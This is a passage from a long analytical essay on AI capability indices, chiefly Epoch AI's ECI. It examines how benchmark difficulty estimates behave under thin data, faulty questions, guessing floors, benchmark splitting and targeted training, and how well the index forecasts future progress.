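The scores alone didn't determine these abilities. Only 6% of the matrix was filled, with about six scores for the average model or human group, and repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities. The developers therefore added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and they expected, but didn't require, each new release in a model family to improve on the last. With both assumptions, ten runs agreed on what the four abilities were, but four of them still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, mainly on agentic tasks.

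The developers then checked how well each version predicted scores left out of the fitting one at a time. The four-ability version beat the one-ability index by about 1,000 points on their measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. It beat a four-ability version without the added assumptions by only about 107 points, so most of the gain came from the extra abilities. This is evidence that adding abilities can improve predictions as well as fit.

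Four abilities might not help as much in an index of models alone. The comparison included humans, whose strengths differ from those of models far more than Claude's differ from GPT's, so one ability was bound to predict their scores badly. The developers also entered the same model several times, once for each reasoning-length setting. When they left out one of these scores, a near-identical version of the model often remained in the data, so the model's profile could be inferred from it. Leaving out scattered scores also doesn't test predictions for stronger models or new benchmarks.

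The legacy ability shows how missing data can produce a misleading dimension. Nobody had run the eight benchmarks that define it most purely on any model newer than mid-2024. The best human groups rank above today's leading models on it, but only because those models' values come from the added assumptions instead of test results. The ability may reflect when evaluators stopped using certain tests more than it reflects a distinct skill.

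Extra abilities would be more useful if each model had more results, as they were in the question-level tests by Krumdick and colleagues when there were more answers. An index that requires only four informative scores per model can't reliably estimate four abilities from those scores without strong assumptions.

### A benchmark without a single difficulty

When capability is a single number, a benchmark's difficulty can be reported as the capability at which the expected score is 50%. If models differ in more than one ability, many combinations of abilities give that score, so the difficulty is no longer a single number.

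On an imaginary coding benchmark, a model needs a software score of 167 to get half the tasks right. Claude Fable 5.1 had that software score in September, with a general ECI of 164. GPT-6 Astra's software score was two points below its general ECI, so a later model with Astra's profile would need a general ECI of 169 to reach 50%. The benchmark's difficulty on the general scale is therefore 164 for models like Fable 5.1 and 169 for models like Astra.

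A one-number fit must use a single difficulty for the test. If that difficulty were 166.5, halfway between the two, and the slope were 0.1, the fit would predict 44% for Fable 5.1 and 56% for the later Astra-like model, although both would score 50%. The fit treats these six-point errors as noise, but they would recur for every model with the same profile. The fitted difficulty also depends on how many models of each kind took the test.

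ARC-AGI is easier than GPQA for most people but harder for many models, so neither benchmark is harder for everyone. Epoch AI therefore describes its scale as measuring difficulty for AI systems, not humans. Even among AI systems, a difficulty estimate only applies to models with a fairly typical mix of strengths. A model built for one field can do much better on that field's benchmarks than the index implies. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, such a model may have a low overall score even if it is very capable in its field.

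## Why is difficulty uncertain for benchmarks that models mostly fail?

Even if a single number describes the models well, the fit has to estimate each benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%. That point lies between the models' capabilities when some score below 50% and others above. But when every model scores close to zero, the fit has to extrapolate the curve of score against capability upwards from its lower tail, and a small error in the tail becomes a large error in the difficulty.

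Suppose two models with ECI scores of 150 and 155 take a new benchmark, and the first scores 2%. Inverting the logistic curve turns 2% into −3.89, which must equal slope × (150 − difficulty). The second model's score gives a second equation, so we can solve for both unknowns:

| Second model's score | Slope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.083 | 197 |
| 4% | 0.143 | 177 |
| 5% | 0.189 | 171 |

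If the second model scores 3% instead of 4%, the estimated difficulty rises by about 20 points, as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. By contrast, on a benchmark where the first model scores 40%, the estimated difficulty is 152.8 if the second scores 58%, 152.6 if it scores 59% and 152.5 if it scores 60%.

The reason is that the lower tail of a logistic curve is almost an exponential:

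score ≈ exp(slope × (capability − difficulty))

When models fail most of a benchmark, each extra point of capability multiplies the score by about the same factor. We can estimate this growth rate from their scores, but the benchmark's difficulty is set by the middle of the curve, where growth slows down. No model has reached that point, so the scores give little information about where it is.

The difficulty estimate also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating capability to score. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the two performed similarly well in cross-validation, which tests a fit on scores left out of it. But if a model scores 2% at a capability of 150 and 4% at 155, the logistic curve through those points reaches 50% at 177, while the straight line reaches it at 270. We therefore can't use their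 similar accuracy across the whole matrix to decide which curve to trust here.

### How much a low score reveals

The Fisher information, which adaptive tests use to choose questions, also measures how informative a score is about difficulty. Capability and difficulty enter the formula only through the gap between them, so a score is equally informative about both. If the slope is known, the information is again proportional to slope² × p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score. This proportionality is exact for single right-or-wrong answers and approximate for whole benchmarks in the Bayesian ECI, where the noise shrinks towards both ends of the score range.

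| Expected score | p × (1 − p) | Scores needed to match one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 0.048 | 5.3 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 13 |

A score near 2% thus carries about a thirteenth as much information as one near 50%. It has even less influence in the original least-squares fit, which assumes every score is equally noisy. Influence in that fit depends on the square of p × (1 − p), so a 2% score counts about 1/160 as much as a 50% score.

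These figures understate the uncertainty from low scores, because they are calculated as if the slope were known. Suppose the two models at 150 and 155 each answer 1,000 questions, with true success rates of 2% and 4%. If we knew the slope, chance on individual questions would give the difficulty estimate a standard error of about 0.9 points. If we estimate the slope from the same two scores, the standard error is about 9 points. For a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 152.5, halfway between the models, it is 0.3 points whether or not we know the slope.

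Testing more models reduces the uncertainty in a benchmark's difficulty most when their capabilities are far apart. If ten models with capabilities near 150 all score about 2%, we can estimate the height of the curve of score against capability at 150, but we learn almost nothing about its slope.

The ECI scores themselves suffer less from all this, because a benchmark has little influence on the estimates for models far below its difficulty.

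### The error bars on the newest benchmarks

Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks had difficulties well above the capabilities of the best models at the time, but they thought these estimates were probably somewhat too high. The newest benchmarks had few high scores, so most of their data lay on the flat part of the curve. For example, most scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, were clustered near the bottom.

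A flat curve explains why the difficulty estimates are uncertain, but not why they should be too high. The example with two models suggests one reason. If the second model's true rate is 4%, a score one point too low raises the estimated difficulty by 20 points, while a score one point too high lowers it by only 7, so errors that cancel out in the scores still raise the difficulty estimate on average. Ho and colleagues judge that the estimates are too high but don't measure by how much. Their simulations of accelerating progress don't measure it either, because they used only scores within a middle range, such as 5% to 95%.

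The newest benchmarks also had much wider error bars. Like the bars for models, these show how far one value can move before the total error across the whole matrix rises by 5%, so they aren't confidence intervals. Adding a thousand scores from unrelated benchmarks would increase the total error, and therefore the size of a 5% rise, so a benchmark's bar would get longer even if its own scores hadn't changed.

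The method behaves especially oddly for hard benchmarks. If 20 models each score 3% on a benchmark, raising its difficulty without limit pushes their expected scores towards zero, but this adds only 20 × 0.03², or 0.018, to the sum of squared errors. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of about 0.01 for their 1,324 scores. Even if the error on the fitted data was only half that, a 5% rise in the sum would be about 0.3. Raising the difficulty can't add that much error, so only the penalty on large numbers can limit how far the bar extends upwards. If the slope were 0.1, the bar would extend roughly 20 ECI points downwards, because lowering the difficulty further would push the expected scores far above 3%.

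Epoch AI later used a sounder method, the bootstrap. It drew random samples from the observed scores, refitted the index to each sample, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the expected score at each ECI value. Difficulty and slope can vary together in these refits, as they should. But every refit uses a logistic curve, so the percentile bands can't measure how wrong that curve might be above the highest observed score.

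### FrontierMath and a high-school competition

The data behind that analysis, which run to September 2025, include OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics benchmark that imitates a competition for strong high-school students. They also include FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, which are much harder.

On OTIS Mock AIME, we can read the difficulty almost directly from the scores. The seven entries with an ECI between 136 and 137 averaged 38%, and the six between 139 and 140 averaged 64%, so the 50% point must be near 138.

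No entry scored above 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 at medium effort, with an ECI of 150, scored 25%. A logistic curve through that result and o3's (10% at an ECI of 144) gives a difficulty of 156, while a curve through the same GPT-5 result and GPT-5 mini's (19% at an ECI of 142) gives 175. The real fit is much steadier because it uses all the models at once, but the scatter is still large. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an ECI of 146, scored only 10%, about half the score of GPT-5 mini, which has a lower ECI.

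Epoch AI's current methodology gives difficulties only for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, without intervals. Both difficulties are well below the ECI scores of the best models, so these benchmarks have models on both sides of the 50% point. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said it planned to publish benchmark difficulties. For hard benchmarks, the intervals would be at least as useful as the estimates.

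### What the fit assumes when data are thin

The fit always returns a difficulty estimate, even when the scores hardly determine it. In that case, the estimate comes mostly from the penalty or the priors.

In the least-squares version, the penalty pulls difficulties towards zero, which lowers the estimate for a hard benchmark. If the penalty also pulls slopes towards zero, it flattens the curve. A flatter curve through the same low scores reaches 50% at a higher capability, which raises the estimate. The net effect depends on where the scale's arbitrary zero lies.

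In the Bayesian version, the slope of a benchmark with few scores is estimated using the other benchmarks. The table shows the effect this can have when one model, with an ECI of 150, has a score on the new benchmark.

| Model's score | Difficulty with WeirdML's slope (0.08) | Difficulty with ARC-AGI's slope (0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 150 |
| 40% | 155 | 152 |
| 10% | 177 | 160 |
| 2% | 199 | 169 |

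At a score of 40%, the choice of slope hardly affects the estimated difficulty, but at 2% it changes the estimate by 30 points. Borrowing a slope from older benchmarks is reasonable if the new benchmark resembles them. But the best-estimated slopes come from benchmarks with plenty of mid-range scores. A benchmark designed to be hard for current models may have a different mix of problems, and its few low scores aren't enough to correct a wrong slope.

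The flat prior on difficulty also affects the estimate. An expected score near 2% is consistent with a wider range of difficulties if the curve is shallow than if it is steep. Treating all difficulties as equally plausible in advance therefore gives more weight to shallow curves, which imply higher difficulties when scores are this low. Suppose the typical slope is 0.1 and the spread of slopes is 0.5, the centre of Epoch AI's prior. The typical slope puts the difficulty at 189 for a score of 2%, but the flat prior raises the median estimate to about 200, with a 90% range from 172 to 264. The Bayesian version may therefore also overestimate the difficulty of hard benchmarks, at least until more scores are available.

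### Zeros and small question counts

On a benchmark with 50 questions, each question is worth two percentage points. If the second model in the first example has a true success rate of 4%, there is a 27% chance that it gets exactly one question right. It then scores 2%, the same as the first model, so the estimated slope is zero. There is a 13% chance that it gets none right, which makes the slope negative. So in about 40% of cases, the two scores give no sensible estimate of difficulty. Measuring a 4% success rate to within half a percentage point (one standard deviation) would take about 1,500 questions.

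For the same reason, a single flawed question can matter. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a faulty problem statement in the benchmark's hardest tier. Epoch AI corrected it and re-ran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected problem, and Epoch AI adjusted the scores. It did not re-run models at or below 10%. Probably few of them would have solved the problem, but one extra success would have raised a low score by a much larger proportion than a high one.

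Scores of exactly zero cause a separate problem in the Bayesian fit, because Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1%. A model that gets 0 out of 50 might have a true success rate of 1% or of 0.01%. With a slope of 0.1 and a model at 150, those rates correspond to difficulties of 196 and 242. A score of 0 out of 50 is 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate, which is weak evidence for the higher difficulty. But if the benchmark's noise level is 0.1, the fit treats the recorded 0.1% as about 45 times as likely at the higher rate, which is strong evidence for the lower difficulty. Tim H found the same weakness in the treatment of perfect scores.

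### Guessing floors and faulty questions

The standard formula has no floor at the guessing rate, so lucky guesses count as a sign of ability. Suppose our two models score 27% and 29% on a four-option test. Fitting the formula without a floor gives a very shallow curve, with a slope of 0.02 and a difficulty of 200. If the curve starts from a guessing rate of 25%, as in the formula that Zhou and colleagues used, the slope is 0.14 and the curve reaches 50% at a capability of 170. The curve's midpoint is a score of 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%, which it reaches at a slightly higher capability of 175. Ho and colleagues note that when the limits aren't 0% and 100%, the fitted difficulty refers to this midpoint.

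Ignoring the floor can also make a test look too easy. If only the first model has taken the test and the fit uses a borrowed slope of 0.1, the estimated difficulty is 160 without a floor, but with one, a model would need a capability of 179 to score 50%.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the four-ability version that includes humans, sets a guessing floor for each benchmark in advance. This removes the systematic error, but scores still vary by chance. On a test with 200 four-option questions, pure guessing has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, more than the gap between 27% and 29%. Scores can even fall below the floor, as when skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would average 25%.

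Faulty questions can cap a benchmark's scores. If half of the answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 50%. In a formula where scores eventually reach 100%, this plateau will look like extreme difficulty. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes adding a ceiling for this reason.

However, we can't tell from low scores where that ceiling is. If our two models score 2% and 4%, the slope is 0.146 with a ceiling of 60% and 0.143 without one. Both curves match the two scores exactly, but the curve with the ceiling reaches 50% at 184 and the other at 177. We would need models that score far higher to tell which curve is right.

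## Do difficulty estimates change with the models and benchmarks in the fit?

More scores make a benchmark's difficulty estimate more precise only if the benchmark has a single difficulty. In psychometrics, the ideal is invariance, which means that a question has the same difficulty whichever group of people takes the test. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so under invariance the estimates from two groups can differ only by a shift and a stretch. Suppose one group's answers give three questions difficulties of 140, 150 and 170. Another group's answers could give 10, 15 and 25, because the second gap is still twice the first. Difficulties of 10, 15 and 40 would violate invariance, because the second gap would be five times the first.

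If the logistic formula is correct, fitting it to weak models should give the same difficulties as fitting it to strong models, apart from chance errors. A capability index relies on this invariance because it places each new model using difficulties estimated mostly from other models' scores.

### When equally capable models find a test unequally hard

Invariance fails when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering the same question correctly. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. For example, an arithmetic problem about cricket scores may be easier for students who know the game than for students who are equally good at arithmetic but don't.

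Language model families differ in this way too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability implies, as do Gemini models on GeoBench. To see how this affects difficulty, suppose there are a coding family and an image family whose models all have a capability of 150, and two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1.

| Benchmark | Coding family's score | Image family's score | Difficulty from coding family | Difficulty from image family | Difficulty from both |
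|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60% | 40% | 146 | 154 | 150 |
| Images | 40% | 60% | 154 | 146 | 150 |

Which benchmark is harder depends on the model family, so changing the scale's zero or unit cannot reconcile the two families' estimates. The combined estimate of 150 holds only if the fit includes equal numbers of models from each family. If three quarters of the models came from the coding family, the software benchmark would have a difficulty of 148 and the image benchmark 152, even though no model's score had changed.

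Differential item functioning is always relative to the other benchmarks. If the coding family had scored 60% on both tests, we would conclude that its models were more capable. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether software is unusually easy for these models or images are unusually hard.

### What the robustness tests compared

Ho and colleagues refitted their model in several ways to see how much the results depended on their choices.

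| Change | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A different anchor benchmark | Capabilities and difficulties | Very small changes |
| A different minimum number of benchmarks per model | Capabilities | Similar values, with more outliers when the minimum was lower |
| Random benchmarks dropped, 100 times | Growth of the best models' capability per year | Median of 0.54 units, 95% range from 0.43 to 0.64 |
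| Models from before 2023 added | Capabilities and growth per year | Growth of 0.42 units instead of 0.55 |

Only the first test has results for difficulties, and it is easy to pass. It changes the anchor but not which scores are in the fit. Changing the anchor should only shift and stretch the scale, so any other change in the difficulties comes from the penalty on large numbers, which depends on the scale.

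The result from dropping benchmarks concerns the trend, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, or roughly 10 to 15 points a year on the ECI scale. The trend can be this steady even if individual difficulty estimates change a lot, because it averages over many benchmarks and errors in opposite directions cancel. Random selection also tends to preserve the mix of subjects, so if a third of the benchmarks are about mathematics, about a third of a typical selection will be too. Dropping all the mathematics benchmarks at once would be a harder test.

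Adding older models lowered the growth rate to just below the bottom of that range. This may only mean that progress was slower before 2023. The capabilities are a better check of invariance, because Ho and colleagues list them for several models in both fits. The last column below shows the values from the main fit multiplied by 0.943, plus 0.111.

| Model | Main fit | With older models | Main fit, shifted and stretched |
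|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 2.61 | 2.61 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 match by construction, since they determine the shift and the stretch, but the three models between them also match to two decimal places, as invariance requires. This is encouraging, though the test was mild because it added only about 100 scores to more than 1,300, and models from before 2023 probably have few results on the benchmarks that matter most for placing GPT-5. A stronger test would be to fit the index to OpenAI's models alone, then to Anthropic's alone, and compare the two sets of difficulties.

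### Splitting a benchmark doubles its weight

The set of benchmarks in the fit depends partly on how their designers happened to group the questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give its questions about twice as much weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a coding benchmark and 40% on a mathematics benchmark, both with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A least-squares fit gives it a capability of 150. If we split the coding benchmark in two and the model scores 60% on each half, its expected score on each benchmark rises from 50% to 53%, and its capability rises to 151.3. With ten coding benchmarks, all at 60%, its capability would be 153.3. If many models in the matrix are better at coding than mathematics, their capabilities all rise, which raises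 the estimated difficulty of the mathematics benchmark.

In the Bayesian version, splitting a benchmark also makes the estimates look more certain than they are. A model that is unusually good at coding will do well on both halves, but the fit counts this one strength as two independent pieces of evidence. If each half is as noisy as the whole, the two together give an estimate of the model's capability with about 30% less uncertainty than the whole benchmark gave. A split can also make a model eligible for the index by raising the number of benchmarks it has results on from three to four.

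FrontierMath has an original version and a newer one, v2. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that when a model has taken both, only its v2 score enters the fit. This prevents double counting, but it also means that no model has scores on both versions in the fit, so their difficulties have to be compared through results on other benchmarks.

The same list has separate entries for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, and for CL-bench and CL-bench Life. Newer versions can add information, especially if they are harder, so it makes sense to keep both. But a skill that several related benchmarks test will influence the index more than one that only a single benchmark tests.

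Fitting to individual questions avoids the splitting problem because each question counts once, whichever benchmark it belongs to. Ho and colleagues recommend this for future work.

### Training aimed at benchmarks

A benchmark can also become easier for newer models because developers train for it. Imagine a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Older models with a capability of 140 were not trained for it and score 27%. Newer models with a capability of 150 would score 50% without such training, but the training adds the equivalent of five points of capability on this benchmark, so they score 62%. If other benchmarks have already fixed the models' capabilities, the logistic curve through these two scores has a difficulty of 146.7 and a slope of 0.15. The fit therefore underestimates the benchmark's difficulty and overestimates its slope for models without the training.

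Some training may only help a model with the exact questions in a benchmark. Kearns cites several studies in which small changes to a question, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, sharply changed models' scores. A difficulty estimated from the original wording may not apply to a paraphrase.

To look for an effect on the index, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers report with benchmarks they don't. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published its own model's score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others. They fitted capabilities to each group separately and repeated the comparison with different anchors.

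Capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about 3 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues then divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see how large a gap chance would produce. A random division produced a gap this large about a fifth of the time (the p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37), so the result isn't statistically significant.

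With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a real effect. If chance gaps are normally distributed around zero, a p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. The result is therefore still compatible with a true gap of 0.3 units, or about 7 ECI points, which is about a third of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

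The test can only detect targeted training that helps some models more than others. If the training helped every model equally on the reported benchmarks, the fit could explain the higher scores by giving those benchmarks lower difficulties. Capabilities would stay the same, and the comparison would show no gap. The two groups also only roughly reflect which benchmarks developers trained for, since a company may publish a score on a benchmark without training for it, or train for one without publishing a score.

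Optimizing for benchmarks plausibly raises some models' scores more than others'. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than developers of proprietary models. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, and a benchmark's estimated difficulty depends partly on how many open-weight models have been tested on it.

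### Faulty questions in FrontierMath

Finding errors in a benchmark's questions can change its estimated difficulty even more. According to Epoch AI, the original FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4. If a model can't get credit on a faulty question, the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 is 57%. Epoch AI therefore rescales the scores so that 57% counts as 100%, and a score of 25% becomes 25 ÷ 57, or about 44%.

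This considerably changes the earlier difficulty estimates, which paired GPT-5's score with either o3's or GPT-5 mini's.

| Highest possible score | Difficulty from GPT-5 and o3 | Difficulty from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 156 | 175 |
| 70% | 153 | 162 |
| 57% | 151 | 154 |

With a ceiling of 57%, both estimates fall and the gap between them shrinks from 19 points to 3. The rescaled scores are closer to the middle of the curve, where small differences between scores affect the difficulty less. The definition of difficulty also changes slightly, to the capability at which a model gets half of the achievable points, a raw score of 28.5%.

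The correction is accurate only if the error rate is. Some faulty questions may still have an answer that models can find, in which case the true ceiling is above 57% and the correction makes the benchmark look too easy. In the middle row, the second estimate is eight points higher with a ceiling of 70% than with a ceiling of 57%.

Epoch AI can only correct errors it knows about. If a benchmark has unknown errors, its estimated difficulty will be too high until someone finds them. The estimate will then fall even if no model's answers change.

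Epoch AI makes a similar correction for guessing. A score of 25% on a four-option test enters the fit as zero.

### How published values have moved

All of these changes can affect the index between editions. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place among 198 models with an ECI of 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. Epoch AI's September table lists Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, both about a point and a half higher.

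A change of scale can't explain why these two models' scores moved, because the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, fix the scale. With perfect invariance and unlimited data, neither score would have changed since June. The movement is small compared with Fable 5's 90% interval in September, which runs from 159.3 to 165.8. It may also come from new results for these two models, so it doesn't show that any benchmark's difficulty changed.

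A longer comparison shows somewhat larger changes. Ho and colleagues published capabilities in 2025 that we can convert to the ECI scale. For the 14 models that also appear in the September 2026 table, leaving out the two anchors, the average difference is 0.9 points and the largest is 2.3. This is small enough to preserve the broad ranking but not the order of similar models:

| Model | Ho and colleagues, converted | September 2026 |
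|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 141.4 | 141.5 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 |

OpenAI's o3-mini fell from first to last among these four models, although its value barely changed. The two Claude models gained the most. A different mix of benchmarks could have caused this, but so could a change in how each model's scores are selected. Ho and colleagues list Claude Opus 4 with a fixed allowance for reasoning, whereas Epoch AI now combines all of a model's settings and takes the highest score on each benchmark.

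That rule also affects the anchor. When Epoch AI launched the index, it assigned 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort. It now assigns 150 to GPT-5's best results across settings. Suppose those results score two points higher on the original scale. The 22 old points between the anchors would then become 20 new ones, and a model that used to score 163 would now score 160. The same conversion applies to benchmark difficulties, so those furthest above the anchors would change the most.

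The benchmarks have also changed. Epoch AI counted 41 in mid-June and 59 by 21 September. The September list no longer includes VideoMME, OSUniverse or the Factorio Learning Environment, three of the benchmarks that most clearly separated Claude from OpenAI's models in the principal component analysis. Other benchmarks have kept their names but changed their content. WeirdML, for example, is now in its second version, so a change in its estimated difficulty could reflect new tasks as well as new models.

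The September list also includes METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues checked their fit against these when they were outside the matrix, so the agreement was independent evidence for the index, but the time horizons can't serve as an independent check on an index that includes them.

None of these comparisons examines the difficulty estimates, and the robustness tests by Ho and colleagues don't track them over time. Most of the data needed to do this exist, and Epoch AI has published the code for the index. An outsider could refit the score matrix from the end of each quarter, put every fit on the same scale, and measure how far each difficulty estimate moved.

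Epoch AI also built a separate cybersecurity index by adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the older, non-Bayesian version of its general fit, which had almost none. The published general scores still come from the fit without these additions. Comparing the difficulties of the shared benchmarks with and without the additions, using the same method for both fits, would show how much a large change in the mix of benchmarks affects the difficulty estimates for the others.

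## How well do these indices forecast future models?

Before indices covered many benchmarks, researchers tried to forecast scores on single benchmarks from training compute. Owen, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), found that compute predicts scores moderately well, but that forecasts are especially hard before scores start to rise steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025), added that predictability depends on the scoring metric. For example, if a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 80% to 90%, its score rises by 10 points with partial credit, but from 11% to 35% if it has to get all ten steps right.

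An index should make forecasting easier. It keeps adding harder tests, so the leading models usually get informative scores on some of them. A forecaster can plot capability against release date and extend the line, even when developers don't publish their training compute. Forecasting this way is still more ambitious than the holdout tests by Ruan and colleagues, who already had other benchmark scores for the models they tested.

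### The forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the models that were the most capable when released. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at this rate would raise capability from GPT-5's 2.65 units to 4.3 in October 2028, or about 189 on the ECI scale, though the paper also gives 4.4 and 4.5 for the same date.

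The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the past rate, but the rate can change. Ho and colleagues mention that growth in training compute might slow, and that AI systems might speed up AI research.

They also tested how well the method would have forecast progress from September 2024, just as the first reasoning models came out. They chose this date as the worst case. The line slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model.

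The size of the miss depends on where the line starts. We can repeat the test with the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. A line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by 2.3 points a year and predicts a score of 131 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150. If the line starts with Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4, it rises by 9.3 points a year and predicts 140. LLaMA-65B looks like a record only because the table begins in 2023. In an older table, Epoch AI scored GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022, almost ten points higher than LLaMA-65B.

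Even this test is easier than a real forecast, because the scores come from a fit to data up to 2026. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had to score the same models using far fewer results.

### From capability to hours of work

A forecast of 4.3 units says little about what such a model could do. Ho and colleagues therefore convert capability into METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Their formula, from the fit with an R² of 0.85, is:

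time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to a time horizon of 181 minutes, or about three hours. A rise of ln 2 ÷ 3.69, or 0.188 units, doubles the time horizon. At 0.55 units a year, one doubling takes 0.34 years, or about four months. The paper's main text gives about five months, but a footnote gives four. A doubling time of five months would fit the slowest growth rate in the confidence interval, 0.45 units a year.

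The projection for October 2028 has a similar problem. Ho and colleagues report a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The table shows what the formula gives.

| Capability in October 2028 | Where it comes from | Time horizon | In weeks of 168 hours | In weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | GPT-5 plus three years at 0.45 | 440 hours | 2.6 | 11 |
| 4.30 | GPT-5 plus three years at 0.55 | 1,330 hours | 7.9 | 33 |
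| 4.66 | GPT-5 plus three years at 0.67 | 5,020 hours | 30 | 125 |
| 4.50 | The highest of the three published forecasts | 2,780 hours | 17 | 70 |

Both ends of the interval match a start at GPT-5's capability of 2.65, but the central estimate only matches a capability of 4.5. Starting from 2.65 throughout would give a central estimate of about 8 weeks. The estimates are also in calendar weeks of 168 hours. Because a time horizon measures how long a person works, 40-hour weeks are easier to interpret, and in those units the corrected estimate is about eight months of full-time work.

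The conversion magnifies small errors because it is exponential. A change of 0.1 units multiplies the time horizon by 1.45, so the disagreement between 4.3 and 4.5 is enough to double it. The published interval also leaves out any error in the conversion. The linear relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon would have to hold from GPT-5's three hours to 1,330 hours, a factor of more than 400.

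### Has progress sped up?

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a change in growth can be detected, using simulated data in which they knew when the change occurred. In a typical simulation, 600 models are released over ten years, and each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. At some point the models' capabilities start to grow faster, while the benchmarks' difficulties keep rising at the old rate. The researchers fitted the index to the simulated scores, then fitted two line segments to the leading models' capabilities. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second segment was steep enough compared with the first.

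With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline about quadrupled the detection time.

The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations where the growth rate never changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm should only raise this to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that need other evidence.

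On the real data, the best break was in April 2024. Growth was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the preset threshold of two. Adding models from before 2023 moved the break to mid-2024 and lowered the factor to about 1.7.

Later analyses have found much the same. With data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after, though it warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. With data up to September 2026, it found gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. These estimates aren't independent, because they rest on many of the same benchmark results.

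April 2024 seems early for the speed-up if reasoning models caused it, since OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. Fitting the record with two connected line segments may explain the early date. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models are almost five points apart on 12 September 2024, so the record seems to have jumped as well as started to rise faster. Connected segments can't jump, so the second one has to start before the jump to get near the higher scores of late 2024.

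Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the most careful of these studies, compares eight growth curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by the curves' prediction errors over the next six months. They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics questions, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

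For the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Progress was about two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The conclusion held when the researchers smoothed out differences in how often companies release models, which can make progress look faster than it is. But several accelerating curves did about as well on each measure, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

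The winning curve also relies on some hindsight. The tests on the ECI begin in June 2024, when there were no reasoning models and so a forecaster had no reason to draw a separate line for them. The result is good evidence that progress changed in late 2024, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

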